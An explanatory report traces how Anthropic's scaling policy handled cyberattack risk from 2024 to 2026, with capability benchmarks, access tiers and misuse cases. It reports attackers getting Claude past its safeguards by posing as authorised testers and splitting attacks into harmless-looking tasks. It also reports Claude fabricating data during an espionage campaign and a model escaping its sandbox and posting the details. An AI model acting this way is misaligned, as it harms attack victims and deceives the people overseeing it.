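# Anthropic's position on AI-enabled cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk

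## How did Anthropic's policy treat cyber operations in October 2024?

In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing the catastrophic risks that its own models might create. It has revised the policy several times since. The first version defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). A large enough cyberattack could meet this definition through financial damage, even if it did not kill thousands of people.

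Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. In it, Anthropic named cyberattacks as something that might require stronger safeguards, but set no threshold at which those safeguards would become mandatory.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Under the policy, Anthropic defines Capability Thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability that would make a model too risky with its current protections. Once a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must have the corresponding Required Safeguards in place. The safeguards are grouped into numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each standard has a deployment half, which guards against misuse by users, and a security half, which guards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

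In October 2024 every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which included a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. To meet the much stricter ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic has to show through red-teaming (attacks by its own or hired testers) that realistic adversaries are highly unlikely to consistently get catastrophic help from the model. The ASL-3 security standard requires protection against criminal hacking groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, among others.

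The policy put the burden on Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold. Staff had to run a comprehensive assessment whenever a model had either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) over the last model tested in full, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. To make their case, they had to map the likely threats and test versions of the model without its safety training. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If the case failed, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

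Version 2.0 contains two such thresholds. The first concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy compares this with what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, funding and up to a year. A model that crosses the threshold must meet both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard.

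The other threshold concerned autonomous AI research and development. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic defined a dramatic speedup as roughly a thousandfold rise in effective training compute within one year, compared with an average of about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model that reached this threshold would require at least the ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic expected to need more.

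### The cyber entry

Alongside the thresholds, Anthropic kept a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might need more protection than ASL-2 gave. The list had one entry, cyber operations, which Anthropic defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It gave three examples:

- discovering novel chains of zero-day exploits, meaning attacks that string together software flaws for which no patch yet exists;
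- developing complex malware;
- orchestrating extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

The entry has a column headed "Ongoing Assessment" instead of Required Safeguards. In it, Anthropic said it would consult experts in cyber operations about how frontier models might both strengthen and weaken cyber threats. It would consider tiered access (different users get different capabilities) or phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. It would run tests, including specialised ones, before or after deployment, and document any salient results alongside its Capability Reports, the internal documents in which it argues that a model is still below the thresholds. In a footnote, Anthropic said it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

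Most of this committed Anthropic to very little. It could keep its promise to consider tiered access just by considering it, and because testing may come after a model's release, the policy did not require Anthropic to delay a release until testing was done. Anthropic only hoped to provide an update every six months. The more substantial undertaking is in the paragraph above the entry, where Anthropic said it aimed to work out what the cyber threshold and its safeguards should be for a future version of the policy.

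Anthropic gave two reasons for waiting. It did not yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards should follow. It also thought that, by the time models had these abilities, evidence might show that a higher standard was unnecessary, "for example, because of the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes". Someone who finds a software flaw can exploit it or fix it, so a model that finds flaws quickly might help software maintainers at least as much as it helps intruders.

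Anthropic took the opposite view of CBRN weapons. It wrote that help with such weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

Anthropic's case for not setting a cyber threshold rests mostly on the defensive argument, because uncertainty alone did not stop it from setting a threshold elsewhere. In an appendix, it admitted that it was also unsure how to choose a specific CBRN threshold, but it set one anyway, backed by a confidential list of worrying capabilities. Of the three cyber examples, the defensive argument is strongest for finding flaws, since defenders can run the same search first, though they then have to write the patch and get people to install it. The argument is much weaker for malware and stealthy intrusion, where the defensive use is mostly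 practice and study.

Another passage in the policy is hard to reconcile with the contrast. Anthropic's list of attackers that ASL-3 security need not stop included about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attack chains using zero-days. That skill is very close to the first example in the cyber entry. A widely available model that had it could therefore give many more people a rare capability, and Anthropic cited the same worry about a growing number of capable attackers for CBRN.

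Persuasion ranked even lower than cyber operations, which at least had a definition and a testing plan. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but it left persuasion out of its commitments because the subject was not yet understood well enough.

### Two hypothetical models

Suppose Anthropic had trained two models in late 2024. Model A can guide a biology graduate through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Model B can't do that or replace an AI researcher, but it can chain zero-day vulnerabilities to break into well-defended networks. The table shows what version 2.0 of the policy required Anthropic to do with each model.

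| | Model A (over the CBRN threshold) | Model B (advanced cyber skills only) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Full assessment; Anthropic must assume the worst if it cannot rule the threshold out | Cyber tests before or after release; no cyber result to rule out |
| Protection against misuse | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-2, plus a duty to consider tiered access or phased release |
| Protection of the weights | ASL-3 Security Standard | ASL-2 Security Standard |
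| If the stronger safeguards are not ready | Interim measures of equal assurance; failing those, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights | No obligation |
| Training of equally or more capable models | Pause until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place | May continue |
| Notice to the US government | Yes | No |

Anthropic could have taken more precautions with Model B than the table shows, and its usage policy and refusal training would still have applied. The October 2024 policy also contained a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint, and it promised to update its list of thresholds to consider additional risks. A model that chains zero-days would very likely reach the checkpoint, so its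 weights might have been better protected. But Anthropic would have been responding to the model's general coding ability, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from using the model to attack someone.

### Cyber in the 2023 version

Whether this was a step down depends on how much weight one gives to the first version of the policy, which listed cyber alongside CBRN. In that version, Anthropic's example of misuse was that individuals might create "CBRN or cyber threats" with a model's help. Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse in any domain, and named CBRN and cyber as the domains in which it would work out threat models, dangerous capabilities and tests, starting with biology. Before Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model, world-class experts had to try and fail to get catastrophic help from it, and the subjects they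 tried had to include cybersecurity.

The 2023 policy also counted hacking skill in its test for autonomous replication. Early signs of that ability were grounds for ASL-3, and the policy listed five sample tasks, of which a model had to pass half. Three of the five involved small-scale hacking: building a fake copy of Anthropic's API to steal access keys, writing a worm that spreads across poorly secured machines, and getting free access to a deliberately flawed version of the API by inserting database commands into a request. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this trigger with the softer checkpoint described above, saying that abilities at that level would not require ASL-3.

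In its early notes on ASL-4, written in 2023, Anthropic guessed that a model might belong at that level once AI posed a bigger threat to national security than anything else in some important field. It gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. In that scenario, security professionals talking about cybersecurity would mainly mean attacks that AI assisted or carried out. Anthropic stressed that this was speculative, but it considered it possible that cyber risk alone would justify a standard two levels above the one then in force.

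Under a footnote in the earlier policy, a model that first merited ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 if "biological or cyber defenses" improved. Safeguards would come first and could be relaxed once defences were better. By October 2024, the prospect of better defences had become a reason not to specify safeguards in the first place, but only for cyber.

Anthropic's earlier practice had followed the 2023 version of its policy. *Model Card Claude 3*, published in March 2024, reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model at the time, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's advisers judged that Opus had not passed the threshold. Without hints, the model made no meaningful progress and cycled through generic exploits. With detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work, and Anthropic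 noted that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures. Two months later, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still listed cybersecurity alongside CBRN and autonomy as a domain the company tested before deployment. The October policy was looser because it allowed cyber testing after deployment.

So the 2024 version was less binding than the 2023 version. How much less is harder to judge, because the 2023 commitment was vague. The policy itself contained no cyber threshold, only a general definition of dangerous misuse and a plan to fill in the details. The October 2024 definition is more specific than anything in the earlier text, but meeting it no longer made a model ASL-3. Under the 2023 version, a model that substantially raised the risk of a cyber catastrophe was ASL-3 by definition, whereas the 2024 version called only for further study.

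Anthropic did not draw attention to the change. In its changelog, it explained why autonomous replication had lost its threshold but did not mention cyber. Its blog post introducing the new policy, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), covers the two formal thresholds but not the cyber entry. Zach Stein-Perlman, an early outside reader, gave the entry one sentence in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He then pointed out that the policy did not address models that might copy themselves out of the company's control or scheme against their developers.

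### The 2025 revisions

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the first half of 2025 without changing the cyber entry, including its footnote about six-monthly updates. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 31 March, added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold into two levels. Version 2.2 (2025) followed on 14 May. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), it only amended a footnote on which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop.

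Two smaller edits in version 2.1 bear on cyber. Anthropic now described its formal thresholds as its current understanding of "the most pressing catastrophic risks", which implied that cyber was less pressing. It also dropped the promise to update the list of thresholds when a model reached the software engineering checkpoint. It replaced this with a general commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of Required Safeguards, and a pledge to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. The pledge did not apply to cyber because cyber had no threshold. The entry on cyber operations kept its original wording and stayed in force for sixteen months, until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

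## What did Anthropic report about cyber misuse and capability in 2025?

Anthropic sounded more alarmed in its test results and misuse reports as 2025 went on, although its policy on cyber stayed the same. In February it was unsure whether the cyber risk from its models was catastrophic. By November it was telling security teams that a "fundamental change has occurred".

### Student-level hacking

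Most of Anthropic's cyber tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or website to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge usually tests one skill. The company also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of dozens of machines, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, from exploring the network to stealing the data. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic treated the network and range tests as its main indicators of catastrophic risk. It used several of the other puzzles to judge lesser harms such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

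Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy capture-the-flag challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2 for the previous model. It solved none of the four challenges that involved several networked machines. It did better in the three simulated networks, but only with Incalmo, a toolkit that handles the low-level steps of an attack for the model. With Incalmo, it stole all the target data in two of them. Anthropic saw no immediate danger because the toolkit did not yet work outside those scenarios, but called the result "a foreshadowing of the role these models may soon play".

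At this point, Anthropic worried mainly that a model might help unskilled attackers greatly increase the scale of their attacks. It wrote that it was "currently uncertain about whether such risk crosses the catastrophic threshold in expectation". It would run its hardest challenges only if the model succeeded at medium ones in at least three categories, or if experts judged that it significantly helped unskilled attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met neither condition. Under this rule, meeting either one would have led to more tests but no change in safeguards.

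A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described 2024 as a "zero to one" moment for cyber. The team, which tests models for national security risks, wrote that Claude had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate in a year. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, whereas Anthropic's best model a year earlier had solved about 5%. The team also wrote new challenges to make sure Claude had not simply seen the answers in training.

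Claude still lagged behind experts, especially at analysing compiled programs and moving through networks. The team concluded that current models "fall short of thresholds" at which they would substantially raise national security risks. It expected a model to need ASL-3 safeguards soon, partly because of its biology research, but did not mention cyber as a reason.

Anthropic reported that in March 2025 Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in a capture-the-flag competition for high school students, and 30th of 161 in a contest between AI agents and human enthusiasts.

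Anthropic's first threat report of the year, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), was just as restrained. Anthropic considered a network of political social media bots its most novel case. The report also described a skilled programmer who used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked security camera passwords, and a novice who used it to build malware beyond their own ability. Anthropic wrote of both users, "We have not confirmed successful deployment of these efforts."

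### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because of CBRN risk. According to the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic's CBRN tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help. The cyber results could not have triggered the protections, since the policy had no cyber threshold.

In the cyber section of the same card, Anthropic wrote that "cyber requires ongoing assessment" and borrowed the ASL labels for two informal levels of cyber ability. An "ASL-3" model could substantially help unskilled attackers or let elite ones run many more operations. An "ASL-4" model could substantially help sophisticated state hackers or massively expand what they do, for example by letting a poorly resourced state operate like the best hacking groups in the world.

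Anthropic also explained how small attacks might add up to a catastrophe. It estimated that an attack that a large company has to clean up usually costs millions or tens of millions of dollars, and that cyberattacks cause between $100 billion and $1 trillion in direct costs each year. If models automated simple attacks, the number of attacks could rise sharply. The 2023 RSP had counted hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe, so a doubling of ordinary cybercrime might meet that threshold.

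Opus 4 solved 31 CTF challenges across five categories, including 23 of 29 easy ones but only 3 of 14 hard ones. (*From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, a security company that helped with the evaluation, also reports 31 solved, but out of 48 challenges, while the categories in Anthropic's card add up to 58.) Opus 4 was also the first Claude model to solve a network challenge without help. Using Incalmo, it generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three cyber ranges. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

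That conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic did not say what score would have led it to a different one. The card generally gives a threshold next to each result for the biology and autonomy tests, but only a description, a rationale and a score for the cyber tests.

Two months later, Anthropic was more worried about the trend in scores. In *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), it called this "a crucial period" and wrote that, in some situations, models were approaching human skill at hacking.

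### The August extortion case

In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, whom Anthropic tracked as GTG-2002, who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic counted at least 17 victims in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. According to the Japan Times (2025), Anthropic considered this an "unprecedented" case of attackers weaponising a commercial AI tool on a wide scale.

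The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer. Claude searched the internet for vulnerable systems, helped during live break-ins, disguised malware and sorted the stolen data. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal set the goal, gave Claude a file of preferred methods and falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. The only failures Anthropic mentioned were some early attempts to hide the malware, after which Claude suggested other techniques.

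Anthropic did not give a percentage for Claude's share of the work. It wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, went further in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November, Anthropic said humans were "very much still in the loop" in the same case. Both descriptions could be true if one person directed the operation while Claude worked on every stage. Still, readers in August could easily have concluded that the person did less than Anthropic later suggested.

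Two other cases in the report show how differently skilled attackers used the model:

- A ransomware seller in Britain, who seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, sold kits to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.
- A Chinese group that already had broad technical expertise used Claude as an adviser and programmer for nine months against targets in Vietnam, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies.

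The first case is better evidence that AI gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. In the second, Claude mostly made capable hackers more productive.

Anthropic (2025) wrote in its summary of the report that "Agentic AI has been weaponized". Agentic AI is AI that carries out long tasks by itself. In April, Anthropic had expected semi-autonomous abuse to grow as models improved, but its example then was social media bots.

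### The inflection point

On 3 October, *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) made Anthropic's broadest claim so far: "We believe we are now at an inflection point for AI's impact on cybersecurity." Anthropic meant that models had become useful for real security work, and that either their abilities or people's use of them might now grow very quickly.

Its evidence came from defenders as well as attackers. That summer, teams in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used language models, including Claude, to search millions of lines of code for flaws. They found flaws the organisers had planted and others nobody had known about. Anthropic also cited the extortion case and the Chinese group that had targeted telecommunications infrastructure.

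The rest of the evidence was test scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new model that a small team had trained to find and patch software flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 66.7% of programs with 30 attempts at each. It also found previously unknown flaws in more than a third of projects. Thirty attempts at one task cost about $45.

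Anthropic said it had avoided training Claude for work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or malware. But attackers also need to find flaws, and Claude was much better at finding them than at fixing them. In a preliminary test, only 15% of its patches matched human ones closely enough to count as equivalent. That figure is probably too low, since there is often more than one correct way to fix a flaw. Still, the result weakens the argument from 2024 that defenders would benefit as much as attackers.

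Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* covers outside tests of the model, including simulated network attacks. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had also tested the model in cyber ranges with Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic still listed its cyber evaluations in the system card among the tests it ran under the RSP. Cyber was still under assessment when the company released Sonnet 4.5 and, later, Claude Opus 4.5.

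The year's models are easiest to compare on Cybench. The Opus 4.5 score below comes from *Section 3*, which summarizes the cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

| Model | Cybench success rate | Attempts per challenge | Challenges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 10 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56% | 30 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 10 | 37 |
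| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 1 | 35 |

Opus 4.5 solved more on its first try than Sonnet 4.5 did in ten tries. Since more attempts make success more likely, the table understates how much better Opus 4.5 was.

In November, Anthropic wrote that it based its inflection-point claim on evaluations showing "cyber capabilities doubling in six months". In the October post, the six-month figure refers to the rise in the success rate on Cybench from 35.9% to 76.5%. This shows rapid progress, but a success rate depends on how many easy and hard puzzles a test contains, so doubling it does not mean that a model can do twice as much damage. Anthropic also wrote in October that many of the model's abilities were "nascent" and did not yet match those of security professionals.

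### The November espionage campaign

In mid-September, Anthropic detected the operation that became its best-known cyber case. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and published a full account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

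The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also pretended to work for legitimate security companies doing defensive tests. Claude explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software.

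Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a system to attacking it. They also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In its blog post on the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

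Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Even so, Anthropic believed this was "the first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale". It also asked why it should keep releasing models that people could misuse like this, and answered, as it had in 2024, that defenders need the same abilities. It added that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the campaign.

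### The dispute over the report

Some security researchers doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the November report contained few technical indicators, which are details such as web addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The report lists none, although Anthropic said it had shared information with affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had published the ransomware seller's web and email addresses.

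The report also names no victims and does not explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take most of the account on trust. There may be good reasons to keep such details private during an espionage investigation.

The doubts about autonomy are harder to settle, because Anthropic did not define what it counted as work. It based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. If it mostly counted actions, a model that makes thousands of small requests would account for nearly all of them, even if the few human decisions mattered most. Anthropic also argued that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The pace does show that the attackers had automated the process, but their own framework provided some of that automation by tracking each attack and moving it from one phase to the next.

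The errors make Anthropic's estimate of human effort even less certain, because checking invented results takes time. Anthropic did not say whether the estimate included checks the attackers did outside Claude.

Anthropic corrected one figure the day after publication. Its blog post had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". That is still faster than any person could work. The broader finding, that Claude carried out much of a real intrusion campaign, would be false only if Anthropic had badly misread its logs. The exact share of the campaign that Claude carried out is much less certain.

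### How much harm the attacks did

None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. If each of the 17 organisations in the August case had lost $100 million, roughly the top of Anthropic's range for an attack on a large company, the total would have been $1.7 billion, far below the hundreds of billions in the RSP's 2023 definition. The criminal also stole data rather than locking victims' systems, and locking them would have been more dangerous for hospitals and emergency services. GTG-1002 stole information and left backdoors in the networks, but Anthropic reported no destruction.

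The cases show that attacks were becoming faster and needed fewer people. After the November case, Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could "now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". That case is weak evidence for the conclusion, because GTG-1002 was a well-resourced state group with the skill to build its own framework. The ransomware seller's case is better evidence that novices can do more with AI, but Anthropic did not report any large attack that used the seller's kits.

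The GTG-1002 attacks fit better with the other half of Anthropic's informal "ASL-3" level from May, in which a model lets elite attackers run many more operations. Anthropic reported that the group used Claude to attack several major organisations at once with little human effort. It is unclear whether this was a "substantial" expansion, because only a handful of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded and Anthropic never said how many would count as substantial.

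## How did Anthropic respond to stronger hacking ability in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its strongest model to the general public, largely because it could hack so well. By October, the company was selling the public a model it called its best yet at cyber work. Filters blocked most of that work, and security professionals could apply to have them loosened.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

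*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, called Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February, a "notable jump" in cyber ability. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was a much larger jump. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model can exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded 15.2% of the time and Mythos Preview 84%, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos system card. In 72.4% of cases, Mythos gained full control over what code the browser ran. It also raised the CyberGym score from 67% to 83% and solved every Cybench challenge, so Cybench can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

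Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day flaws within a few weeks. SecurityBrief reported two examples, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in the video software five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for cyber work and attributed its skill to general coding and reasoning. If that is right, other developers' models may gain the same skill just by getting better at programming.

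The total number of vulnerabilities was less clear than the examples. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat* reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham spoke of "tens of thousands" of high-risk vulnerabilities. Anthropic's launch announcement put the number in the thousands. Outsiders could check only a few of them at that point.

Mythos could also exploit the vulnerabilities it found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes engineers who woke up to a complete, working exploit that the model had written overnight. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and posted details of the escape online.

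### The decision to withhold Mythos

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos could autonomously find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and that these skills could speed up attacks if the model were widely available. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos only to organizations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity work.

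Anthropic named this program Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. According to Space War's *The Day the Locks Broke*, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The program began with about 50 partners. In June, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more, each of which had to pass a security check.

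Anthropic had reportedly also warned US officials about the model in private. Outsiders can't check what it told them, so the system card is the better source for Anthropic's reasons.

The RSP did not require any of this. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the same document, it concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". That conclusion covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, for which the policy had no threshold.

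Mythos closely resembles the hypothetical Model B, for which the 2024 policy required little more than considering tiered access or phased release. Anthropic voluntarily went much further in 2026.

### Outside tests and critics

The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The institute found some improvement on capture-the-flag puzzles and much more on multi-step attacks.

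The hardest part was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model did so in 6 of 10. Mythos was by then the first model to have finished both of the institute's simulated networks, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

The rise from three to six could easily be chance, with only ten attempts each. The simulation also doesn't show how the model would do against a real company, where security staff may spot an intruder and shut them out. Still, Claude could now complete a long attack on an outside tester's network, when a year earlier it had needed a special toolkit to get through Anthropic's simulated networks.

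Some critics thought the reaction was overblown. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign" because Anthropic had offered little evidence at launch. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and reported that attackers had exploited only two.

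The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Garrity was counting flaws that Anthropic had reported so that someone could fix them. If few attackers used them, the flaws may have been unimportant, or the warnings may have worked. We can learn little from the figure about what criminals would have found with access to Mythos. His complaint about the launch is fairer, since Anthropic asked people to believe in thousands of flaws that it could not yet describe.

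OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also criticized the limits on Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). On 30 April, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. OpenAI's decision makes it harder to dismiss the restrictions as one company's publicity stunt, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was right.

Others thought that Anthropic had no responsible alternative. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He argued that OpenAI had acted on a general worry, whereas releasing Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card zero-days for nearly all important software. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, argued more narrowly that such models shorten the time between the discovery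 of a flaw and its first use in an attack, which makes unpatched systems more dangerous.

Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a good model for how developers might work with defenders, but asked whether AI companies should decide who gets invited and on what terms.

### Filters and access tiers

In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of a model like Mythos, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. In June, it introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is public and has cyber classifiers that block risky requests and outputs, while Mythos is for approved users and blocks less. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical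 Infrastructure Organizations* reported that selected infrastructure operators would get Mythos 5 back after a US government-led review that began on 12 June.

Anthropic has changed the classifiers with each generation. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that Fable 5.1 would let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but that it kept "a wider safety margin" elsewhere because the model was better at cyber work. The permission is meant for people checking their own code, but classifiers can't easily identify who owns a piece of code, and anyone can download open-source software. The public version therefore gives attackers some help finding flaws, and the classifiers have to stop them when they try to build an exploit.

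Since April, Anthropic had also run a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals. Anthropic merged this program with Glasswing and created three tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October. The table compares these tiers with ordinary access. Its last column, from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 completed a simulated attack in 50 trials, five at each of ten challenges.

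| Access | Main cyber work allowed | Who can have it | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own code | Anyone | 0 |
| Defense Access | Also investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Vetted organizations and individuals | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Vetted organizations, up to 75 users each | 34 |
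| Specialized Access | Also authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Vetted organizations, up to 25 users each | — |

In all 50 trials without special access, the filters stopped the trial at the first prompt. This is strong evidence that they block open requests for help with an attack, but weaker evidence that they would stop attackers like GTG-1002, who disguised their work as small, harmless tasks. Identity checks make it harder to pose as a security tester, but the filters still have to recognize that the small tasks are part of an attack.

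Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. By December, it had added the newer model Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers.

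This puts into practice the tiered access that Anthropic suggested in 2024. Anthropic now lists the work each group is permitted to do and has a process for checking who belongs to it. But it set up the tiers as part of a product, and the RSP does not require it to keep them.

The tiers also made filters more important to protecting the public. In April, the main protection was that most people could not use Mythos. In October, Opus 5.5 was on general release, and an earlier copy of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), called it "our most capable cyber model yet". If someone finds a reliable way around its filters, they will have a better hacking model than the one Anthropic withheld six months earlier.

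### How attackers used Claude

In June, three Anthropic researchers published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

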